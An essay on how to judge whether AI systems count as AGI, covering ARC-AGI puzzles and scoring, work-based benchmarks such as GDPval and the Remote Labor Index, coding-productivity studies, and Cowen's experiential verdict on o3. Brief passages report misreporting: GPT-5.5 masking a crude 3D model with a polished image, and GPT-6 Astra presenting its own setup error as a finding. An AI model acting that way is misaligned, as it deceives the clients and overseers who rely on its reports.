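Priors are the useful knowledge a system has before it starts on a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalizing is difficult when the test situations differ greatly from those the system has practised on. Suppose two systems with no useful prior knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2 million. They would get equal scores on a test of skill, but under Chollet's formula the quick learner would score 100,000 times higher for that game.

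Differences in efficiency are large in practice too. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, found systems with similar accuracy whose costs differed more than a thousandfold.

Efficient learning may not be all there is to intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole broad, everyday notion reduces to it. Someone who learned slowly but now has excellent judgement scores badly on Chollet's formula, though most people would call her intelligent.

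Chollet's full formula uses the same mathematics of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. His benchmarks are a practical substitute. They require only what he calls core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the ideas that objects persist, that they can collide, and that some things pursue goals. The benchmarks also limit how much experience a system can gain during the test, but they cannot control what it learned beforehand, which matters a lot for models trained on much of the internet.

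### Three generations of puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, there are green lines on a black background, and any area they enclose turns yellow. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle.

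ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. In one kind of task, a strip of small shapes shows which colour goes with each number of holes. The solver must realise this, then colour the larger shapes elsewhere on the grid according to how many holes each has. These tasks take people about 300 seconds.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run the benchmarks, released a very different third version in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. One game, called tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player might first learn how to move, then that touching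 a guard is dangerous, then that the patrols follow a pattern. Later levels combine earlier lessons.

The designers used a rough version of the shortest-program idea to keep the games distinct. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

The foundation also changed how it scores a system. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 count correct answers, but ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed when they first met the game. For each completed level:

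level score = (human actions ÷ system actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The scorers stop a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions. They give no credit for unfinished levels, and they limit the bonus for beating the baseline so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

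In a five-level game, a system might match the baseline on level 1, take twice as many actions on level 2 and three times as many on level 3, and then get stuck. It would score (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 11%) ÷ 15, or about 12%, despite finishing three levels. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore come from slow progress as well as from failure to understand the games.

### What the human baseline means

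The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it. The 100% figure therefore does not show that a typical person can solve every game.

At launch, the human figure for each game came from the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April the foundation switched to roughly the median of the players who had completed the level. Scores were so low that this changed which model led at release, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37% under the original rule, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50% in the revised report.

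The median of those who finished still leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto says humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but it at least explains where its estimate comes from, and one would expect a figure well under 100% if many testers failed to finish.

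The baseline may also favor machines, because the testers had more incentive to finish quickly than to use few moves. They received a fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. They could press keys freely to see what happened, whereas a model can think at length between moves, and this thinking isn't counted in the score.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that the comparison reveals differences a pass-or-fail score would hide, but warns against treating human-like efficiency as the definition of good reasoning. It adds that even if a person and a model made the same moves in the same order, this wouldn't show that they had formed the same ideas about the game.

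### How the scores rose

OpenAI's o3, which had done very well on ARC-AGI-1, scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, except for Astra's ARC-AGI-2 score, which comes from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Time | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness |
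|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |

(Dashes mark scores left out of this comparison. The figure of over 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Alberto.)

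Chollet's argument applies to these gains too, because some of them may come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation replaced its grid puzzles partly because it believes that models had trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar ones. The same doubt arose over Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved far less over the previous model. Opus 5 stated the rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on that type of game, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes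 the ARC-AGI-3 gain to stronger reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

### What the second harness preserves

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because the two harnesses keep different information for the model's next move. On each turn, the model receives the current picture of the game, reasons in private, then sends a reply with its chosen action and any notes for later turns. Suppose it works out in private that a door opens only after two switches are on, but replies only "left". The Standard harness keeps the reply and discards the private reasoning, so on the next turn the model can see that it moved left but has to work out the rule about the switches again.

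The player also loses information in long games. According to OpenAI, the version of this harness in use in July 2026 dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A discovery from level 1 could be gone by level 4, when the player most needed it.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning. When the record grows too long, a feature called compaction replaces the older material with a summary. The model can then continue from its earlier conclusions.

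OpenAI had tried these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is unsound even apart from the settings, because Opus 5 was scored on the hidden games, which are harder.

Astra gained more. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much private thinking the model does:

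| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beats Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The bottom row also suggests that keeping private reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. With reasoning off, there should be little to keep, yet the score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that rise probably comes from better handling of the older record.

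The Standard harness is suited to comparing different companies' models, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other mixes these purposes. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness.

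People disagree about whether the adapter gives a system improper help. In March the foundation said it would use no harness for its official scores, because an AGI should not need people to prepare it for a new kind of task. It had good evidence for this rule, since a harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so its strategies didn't carry over. After OpenAI's July result, Chollet continued to rule out such custom-made aids. But The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings that are open to every customer and that nobody developed for the benchmark, if testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

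Chollet's distinction is reasonable because memory that works the same way in every task gives no hints about the rules of a particular game. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

### Passing the test without being declared AGI

In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called this effectively human parity on the benchmark in a statement on OpenAI's launch page. The result surprised the foundation, which had expected that machines might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. In its notes, Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in its own compact shorthand and used it to plan sequences of moves, which suggests how it avoided the extra exploration.

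ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It does not claim that Astra meets this definition, although some others have called the model AGI. Its main reason is that the test is narrow. In every ARC-AGI-3 game, the rules stay fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is a definite way to win. Much of what people learn to do, such as running a business or raising a child, has none of these features. The foundation also says it made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

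The meaning of "as efficiently" is also open to question. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions, which the technical report calls an opinionated choice. Efficiency could also be measured by cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. By cost, the people were more than 25 times as efficient, and the gap would be far larger if their cost included only the energy their brains used, priced as electricity. Neither figure includes what the system or the person had learned before the test, which Chollet's formula would also count.

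*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more basic worry, that a definition built so tightly around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class and miss general intelligence. This was a reason not to read too much into the best systems' failure when they scored below 1%, and the same caution now applies to Astra's success.

Critics can fairly object that if the foundation replaces its test whenever a system passes, the test can never show that AGI has arrived. The technical report invites this objection by calling the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". Public descriptions have nonetheless promised that the test would show this. In April, Semafor published *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Five months later, a system had nearly perfect marks, but the test's makers said that AGI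 had not arrived.

The foundation's own definition gives it a partial defence. A single failure can refute the claim that a system can acquire "any skill a human can", but no finite list of successes can prove it. While it lasted, each version of ARC-AGI helped refute the claim by identifying something ordinary people could learn and the best systems could not. But a series of tests that can only refute the claim is not an operational definition of AGI, which would need a rule for when to stop testing.

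When o3 beat ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet suggested that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. AI could meet this criterion in principle, but nobody could verify that creating them is impossible. A workable version might give an independent team a year and a fixed budget to find such tasks, and conclude that AGI has arrived if the team fails. The tasks do seem to be getting harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months before a model reached 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months.

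For the next generation, ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses that improvement to improve itself further. Both may be worth measuring, but few untrained people could pass a test of innovation in a 90-minute session. If most people would also fail, a low score would no longer show that a system lacks an ability ordinary people have.

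## Judging a system by the paid work it can do

An employer can test whether someone can do a job by giving them some of the work and looking at what they produce. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, applies the same idea to AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system's speed at solving unfamiliar puzzles and the mental abilities psychologists list matter only where the work requires them.

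OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles put less weight on AGI than the 2018 Charter did. The Charter's definition is still the most useful for a test because it at least specifies something to measure.

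### What we would have to count

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to guide every step, but it leaves unclear how much help is too much. Human employees also get instructions and have someone check their work. "Systems" is plural, so the phrase could describe a large collection of narrow programs, like MIRI's Kludge AI with enough parts added.

"Outperform" could mean working better, faster or more cheaply, and "humans" leaves the comparison group open, as other definitions of AGI do. "Economically valuable work" seems to include plumbing and nursing, since the Charter doesn't limit it to work at a computer. It is less clear whether it includes unpaid work such as looking after a toddler at home, although the same work clearly counts at a nursery.

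The word "most" causes the greatest difficulty. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Sixty do manual and care work for $30,000 a year each, and forty do office work for $90,000 each. Every job consists of ten tasks that take equal time. A system outperforms people at eight of the ten office tasks and at none of the manual or care tasks.

| What we count | System's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
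| Whole jobs | 0 of 100 (0%) | No |
| Tasks | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | No |
| Wages paid for those tasks | $2.88 million of $5.4 million (53%) | Yes |

Measuring output could give yet another result. If the office workers hand over eight of their ten tasks and spend all their time on the other two, they could produce up to five times as much. They will produce less if they have to check the system's work, or if there isn't enough demand for five times as many reports.

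Counting actual job losses is no simpler. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, from the Center for AI Safety, cites more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That figure may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, and it leaves out companies that use AI heavily without dismissing anyone.

The work people pay for also changes. If a system makes translation nearly free, translation will make up a smaller share of what people pay for, which will lower the system's score. People will also find other things to sell. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. A system might therefore outperform people at most of the work of 2018 while they earn their living from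 work that a 2018 list would not have included.

### Why test work at all

The clients who judge paid work have no stake in the definition of AGI. A client who orders a floor plan wants one that a builder can use. A job that requires memory will go badly without it, so nobody has to decide how many points memory deserves in a score. Many people who ask how capable AI is want to know what work it can do, since their own income may depend on the answer.

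A system is probably harder to train for paid work than for an exam, because clients want many different things and don't publish their requests in advance. But once researchers pick a fixed set of tasks, they have another benchmark, though perhaps a more realistic one.

### GDPval compares finished pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own attempt at such a benchmark. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. The resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, well under half of all US wages, so even a perfect score wouldn't by itself satisfy the Charter.

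Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote as a spreadsheet, using a price list and international health standards that the system must find online. On average, a task takes an expert about seven hours.

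For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, so any score depends partly on who is judging.

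In the first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders rated 47.6% of its products as good as the expert's or better. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison published by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Work that loses in GDPval isn't necessarily useless. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Some employers will care more about the rate of catastrophic errors than about the win rate.

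Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much an employer would save. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert then needed 109 minutes to review GPT-5's work, and had to do the task themselves if the work wasn't good enough. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 made the expert only 1.12 times as fast and cut the cost by a factor of 1.18. The older GPT-4o would have slowed the expert down. By the same formula, a model whose work always passed would make the expert about 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

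The tasks are also more self-contained than most office work. They involve no colleagues, proprietary software or follow-up questions, and the request contains nearly all the information the system needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the context.

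### The Remote Labor Index asks whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them bought from people who work through Upwork. They span 23 categories, including architecture, product design, video and audio. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5, and were worth a total of $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of them private so that developers can't train on them.

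Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects on which the system's work is at least as good as the freelancer's by this standard.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was likely even by chance because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so we can't infer much from the figure about whether evaluators would pick the same successes.

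The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned $1,720 of the possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its successes were mostly on cheaper projects. Many failures were clear defects rather than matters of taste. Across all systems, 17.6% of the products had corrupted files or similar faults, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Systems did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

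By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026) give 16.1% for Fable 5.

Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham say that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. Better conditions can't explain the whole rise, though, because Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same harness. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project against $50 for Opus 4.8, mainly because it costs more to run.

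The Center for AI Safety also tested an AI judge in place of the human evaluators. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from the human evaluators. In one project that shows how such a judge can go wrong, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and deliver realistic pictures of it. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, untextured model, and an evaluator would have to open the 3D file to see how crude the model was.

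### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for the judges | Which product is better? | Would a client accept this? |
| Do judges know which is human? | Not officially | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
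| Best score, July 2026 | – | 15.8% |

(The two GPT-5.2 scores come from different reasoning settings. The dash marks a score left out of this comparison.)

Most of the gap is probably explained by the different kinds of product the two benchmarks require. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suit language models. The Remote Labor Index needs products that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so many of its tasks require a system to see or hear whether its work came out right. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to systems' inability to do this.

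The evidence is mixed on whether models fail at projects because of their length. Models win less often on GDPval's longer tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, however, they are no less successful on projects that took people longer, which is why the Center for AI Safety doesn't use METR's time horizons, a measure based on how long tasks take people. For example, a model that produces hours' worth of digital art in minutes can fail to transcribe music that a professional would transcribe quickly.

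A whole project can also fail in more ways. Different views of a house have to show the same house, and one missing file can make the rest unusable. In GDPval, a product with a similar flaw might still win if its other parts were better than the expert's.

The benchmarks also have different grading rules, but neither is consistently stricter. A product can lose in GDPval and still be usable, as the review of GPT-5's losses showed. Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index know which product a human made and may judge the AI's more harshly, though that bias can't explain failures such as empty files.

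We can't infer from scores on text work how a system would do across the rest of the economy. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks, all text-based, and found that AI was improving broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps. Brand and Burnham add that both benchmarks' names overstate their scope, since there is far more remote labour and GDP than either one covers. Even if systems saturated both, Brand and Burnham would expect workers to spend more time delegating and checking, and would not conclude that AI could do whole jobs.

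### More code, but not much more software

Another approach is to look at what happens when people use these systems at work. Programming is a good field to study because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and knew which AI tools they used and when. They estimated each tool's effect with a matched event study, comparing developers' activity before and after they adopted the tool with that of similar developers who did not adopt it at that time.

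Their main measure of coding activity is commits, the batches of changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the versions that developers make available to users, by 30%. MIT Sloan, in an article from September 2026, adds that downloads did not rise correspondingly. (LeadDev and Quartz (2026) report a 20% rise in releases from the same study, beside a 741% rise in lines of code.)

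In an earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller effect. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US but raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%.

Demirer and colleagues explain their result by a "weak link" in production, where the slowest steps limit the whole process. As an invented example, suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent on testing, review and deciding what to build. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a release takes about 77 hours, so they can make 30% more releases in the same time. A large gain at one step can therefore produce only a small gain overall.

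The calculation doesn't tell us why the other 64% stayed slow. Perhaps AI can't do that work, or perhaps companies haven't let it try.

### Missing ability or slow adoption

A lack of general ability would explain the systems' small economic effect. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on Epoch AI's own regular work, including graphic design and planning research. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee, but in every case Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

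Others, including the economist Tyler Cowen, think that the systems are already very capable and that firms and institutions adapt slowly. History gives this view some support, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy while laws, habits and procedures caught up. Patwardhan and colleagues cite this history as a reason for testing models directly, because adoption figures would reveal a new ability too late.

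Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than people adopted the personal computer or the internet. But a person can start using a chatbot without a company changing its procedures, such as how it approves contracts, so individuals can adopt AI quickly while firms adopt it slowly.

We could separate the two explanations by having a system do the complete work of a firm and asking the usual managers to judge the results blind. If they reject the work, the system isn't good enough. If they would accept it but the firm still doesn't use the system, the obstacle is in the firm. Epoch's results suggest that systems aren't good enough for most of its tasks. Epoch soon handed over part of its basic chart work once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably, but a small organisation that studies AI will probably adapt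 faster than a hospital.

Companies that start with AI would provide another test because they have no old procedures to protect. If they need far fewer people than established competitors for the same output, slow adoption explains much of the gap, but if they still hire for the same jobs, the systems probably lack abilities those jobs require. Watching a single model for several years would also help, since any gains that kept growing without improvement in the model would have to come from people learning to use it.

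The freelance results are already some evidence that AI systems lack ability, at least outside text work. The best system still failed on 84% of projects, even though a client who orders an animation doesn't need to reorganise a company to accept the file.

Some cases will remain hard to classify. Suppose a system fails because nobody wrote down how the office handles late payments. The firm could fix this by writing better instructions, so the failure looks like an adoption problem. But a competent new employee would ask a colleague, and a system that has to replace that employee must be able to do the same.

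### Whether economic success can define intelligence

Even if these measurements were perfect, one could object that profit and adoption are effects of intelligence under certain conditions and do not define it. If a government banned Astra from law firms, the model would earn less but its abilities would be unchanged. A product can also succeed economically without general intelligence, as calculators did when they replaced people who did arithmetic for a living.

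This is a strong objection to using profit as the test, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly did. It is weaker against the Charter, which requires systems to "outperform" people at work but doesn't require anyone to hire the systems. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index likewise score work that nobody has to buy. Demand for work is still part of the definition because it determines which abilities count as economically valuable.

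Mazeika and colleagues reply to the calculator example that the people it replaced could learn other jobs, which the calculator could not do. They argue that an AI system able to do all current remote work, without having been fitted to those particular tasks, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they appeared. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction and doesn't follow from the definition. One could test it by giving the system jobs that did not exist when it was trained.

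## Judging a system by using it

Tests of mental abilities, puzzles and paid work all need somebody to choose the tasks and the pass mark in advance. The economist Tyler Cowen used neither when he judged OpenAI's model o3 on 16 April 2025, the day it was released. In *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, a short post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he thought o3 was AGI, "seriously". He told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" He dismissed benchmarks and suggested that AGI might be like pornography, in that he knew it when he saw it.

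Cowen followed up the next day on Marginal Revolution with *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), which gave sample questions about why the novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and how Trump's trade policy will affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He wrote that human experts struggle with these questions and that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics.

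His questions are a fair test of breadth. A critic who can explain Bolaño will probably know little about the art market, and an art dealer may know nothing about Knoxville. A system that answers all three well is broader than almost any one person. But none of the questions has an answer key, so a reader can easily miss a mistake in a fluent answer.

Cowen's question about expectations is useful against people who keep raising their standard for AGI. If somebody said in 2020 that AGI would answer expert questions in any field, and a system now does so, they should explain why they won't call it AGI. One reason might be that they also expected AGI to remember last week's conversation, but never mentioned it because every person can do that. Two users who expected different things of AGI can both answer Cowen's question honestly and still disagree.

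### What Justice Stewart was judging

Cowen borrowed his phrase from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). An Ohio court had fined Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, $2,500 for possessing and showing the French film *The Lovers*. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three, though the six did not agree on why. Stewart thought that the Constitution let states punish only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the term and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly, but he wrote that he knew it when he saw it and that "the motion picture involved in this case is not that".

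The comparison supports Cowen on one point, that a person can reach a sound verdict on a particular case without a general definition. Chief Justice Earl Warren, who dissented, similarly observed that nobody had managed to define "negligence" except in very general terms, but that courts had handled negligence cases reasonably well.

In other ways, Cowen's position was much harder than Stewart's. Stewart could learn the category from the growing number of obscenity cases reaching the court, while Cowen had no earlier AGI to learn from. Our experience of judging general intelligence in other people helps less than it seems to, because we are used to minds in which someone who can discuss the art market can also remember yesterday. Stewart was also saying that a mild film wasn't hard-core pornography, which is easier than identifying the first member of a category that nobody has seen before.

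Obscenity also depends partly on the audience. If a film offends nobody, that is a good reason to say it isn't obscene. But a system's ability to do someone's accounts doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it impressive.

The justices had trouble relying on their individual verdicts. John Marshall Harlan, who watched the same film and would have upheld the conviction, admitted that such cases ultimately depend on how the material strikes jurors or judges. From 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned convictions whenever at least five justices, each applying a separate test, thought that the Constitution protected the material. In *Miller v. California* (1973), Chief Justice Warren Burger counted 31 such cases and complained that the practice had turned the court into a board of censorship for all fifty states.

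*Miller* replaced this practice with a test in three parts. Material is obscene only if:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex;
- it shows sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way; and
- taken as a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

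Jurors may use the standards of their own community for the first two parts. The test therefore still relies on people knowing offensive material when they see it, but it tells them what to look for and whose standards to apply, and higher courts can review the result. Cowen's verdict on o3 had none of these controls. (*Miller* is still the controlling precedent, according to Teaching American History's *Miller v. California*, but it was a 5–4 decision and Stewart joined a dissent, so we can't treat it as his own second thoughts. He did come to regret the fame of his phrase. MTSU's *Jacobellis v. Ohio* mentions that he dreaded having it as his epitaph.)

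### Knowing more than we can tell

The case for judging by use doesn't depend on Stewart. People easily apply words such as "joke", "chair" and "mature", though most couldn't define them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, built a theory on facts like this. *Tacit knowledge* (In the Space of Reasons, 2020) recounts that he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick a friend's face out of a crowd of thousands, but usually can't say how we do it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Polanyi thought that science depends on it too. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains that he saw researchers' hunches as attempts to find the truth, even when nobody could state them formally.

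On this view, we shouldn't ignore an experienced user's verdict just because the user can't turn it into a scoring rule. Similarly, we believe people when they say they recognise their sister, even if they can't give a formula for how they do it.

People become good at recognising faces partly because they find out when they are wrong. Someone who greets a stranger by a friend's name learns of the mistake at once. A manager who thinks a new employee is capable finds out more slowly whether that is right, as the employee's work succeeds or fails. People who use an AI system every day get this kind of correction about whether it can do their work, but not about whether it is AGI, because no event shows that they applied the word wrongly. Their tacit knowledge is therefore good grounds for saying that a system can handle their correspondence, but weaker grounds for saying that it is AGI.

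### What users see that fixed tests leave out

In *On Jagged AGI* (2025), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, responded to Cowen with his own experience of o3. A little over a year earlier, he had asked GPT-4 for marketing slogans for a cheese shop. He now asked o3 to come up with 20 slogans, choose the best, write a financial and marketing plan, analyse the competition, design a logo and build a mock-up of the shop's website. It did all of this from a single prompt in under two minutes. His instructions were vague, so o3 had to fill in the rest with common sense.

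Most benchmarks, including GDPval, avoid vague requests because the answers are hard to mark fairly. Taste is also hard to mark, because there is no answer key for choosing a slogan for a mail-order cheese shop. But the shop's owner can tell quickly whether the system has understood what kind of shop it is.

A user can also see how a system responds to correction. Mollick gave o3 a spreadsheet without saying what was in it, and asked it to work that out and write a statistical report with graphs. He gave o3 feedback on the first version, and it produced a better one. A test that scores only first attempts would not have measured this improvement, which matters a lot to someone deciding whether to work with the system again.

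These are real advantages, but the cheese shop also shows how a demonstration can make a system look better than it is. Anyone can see in a minute that the financial plan exists and reads well. An accountant would need far longer to check whether its figures make sense than o3 took to write it.

Later accounts describe AI working longer and more independently. In November 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Mollick on Google's new Gemini 3. Mollick had debated statistical methodology with an agent that had built its own research environment. He thought the agent still needed a manager to guide and check it, but that the human's job was changing from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work.

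Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment on a *Nature* article arguing that it does, describes a sharper change. The writer has worked in technology for more than 40 years, and until December 2025 would have called the leading models power tools, often valuable and sometimes problematic. Newer models and harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, then seemed to take responsibility and to interact as a capable, educated person would. The writer counted perhaps three jaw-dropping moments in a career, two of them in the previous four to six weeks, and added that anyone shown these newer systems in November 2022 would have called them intelligent.

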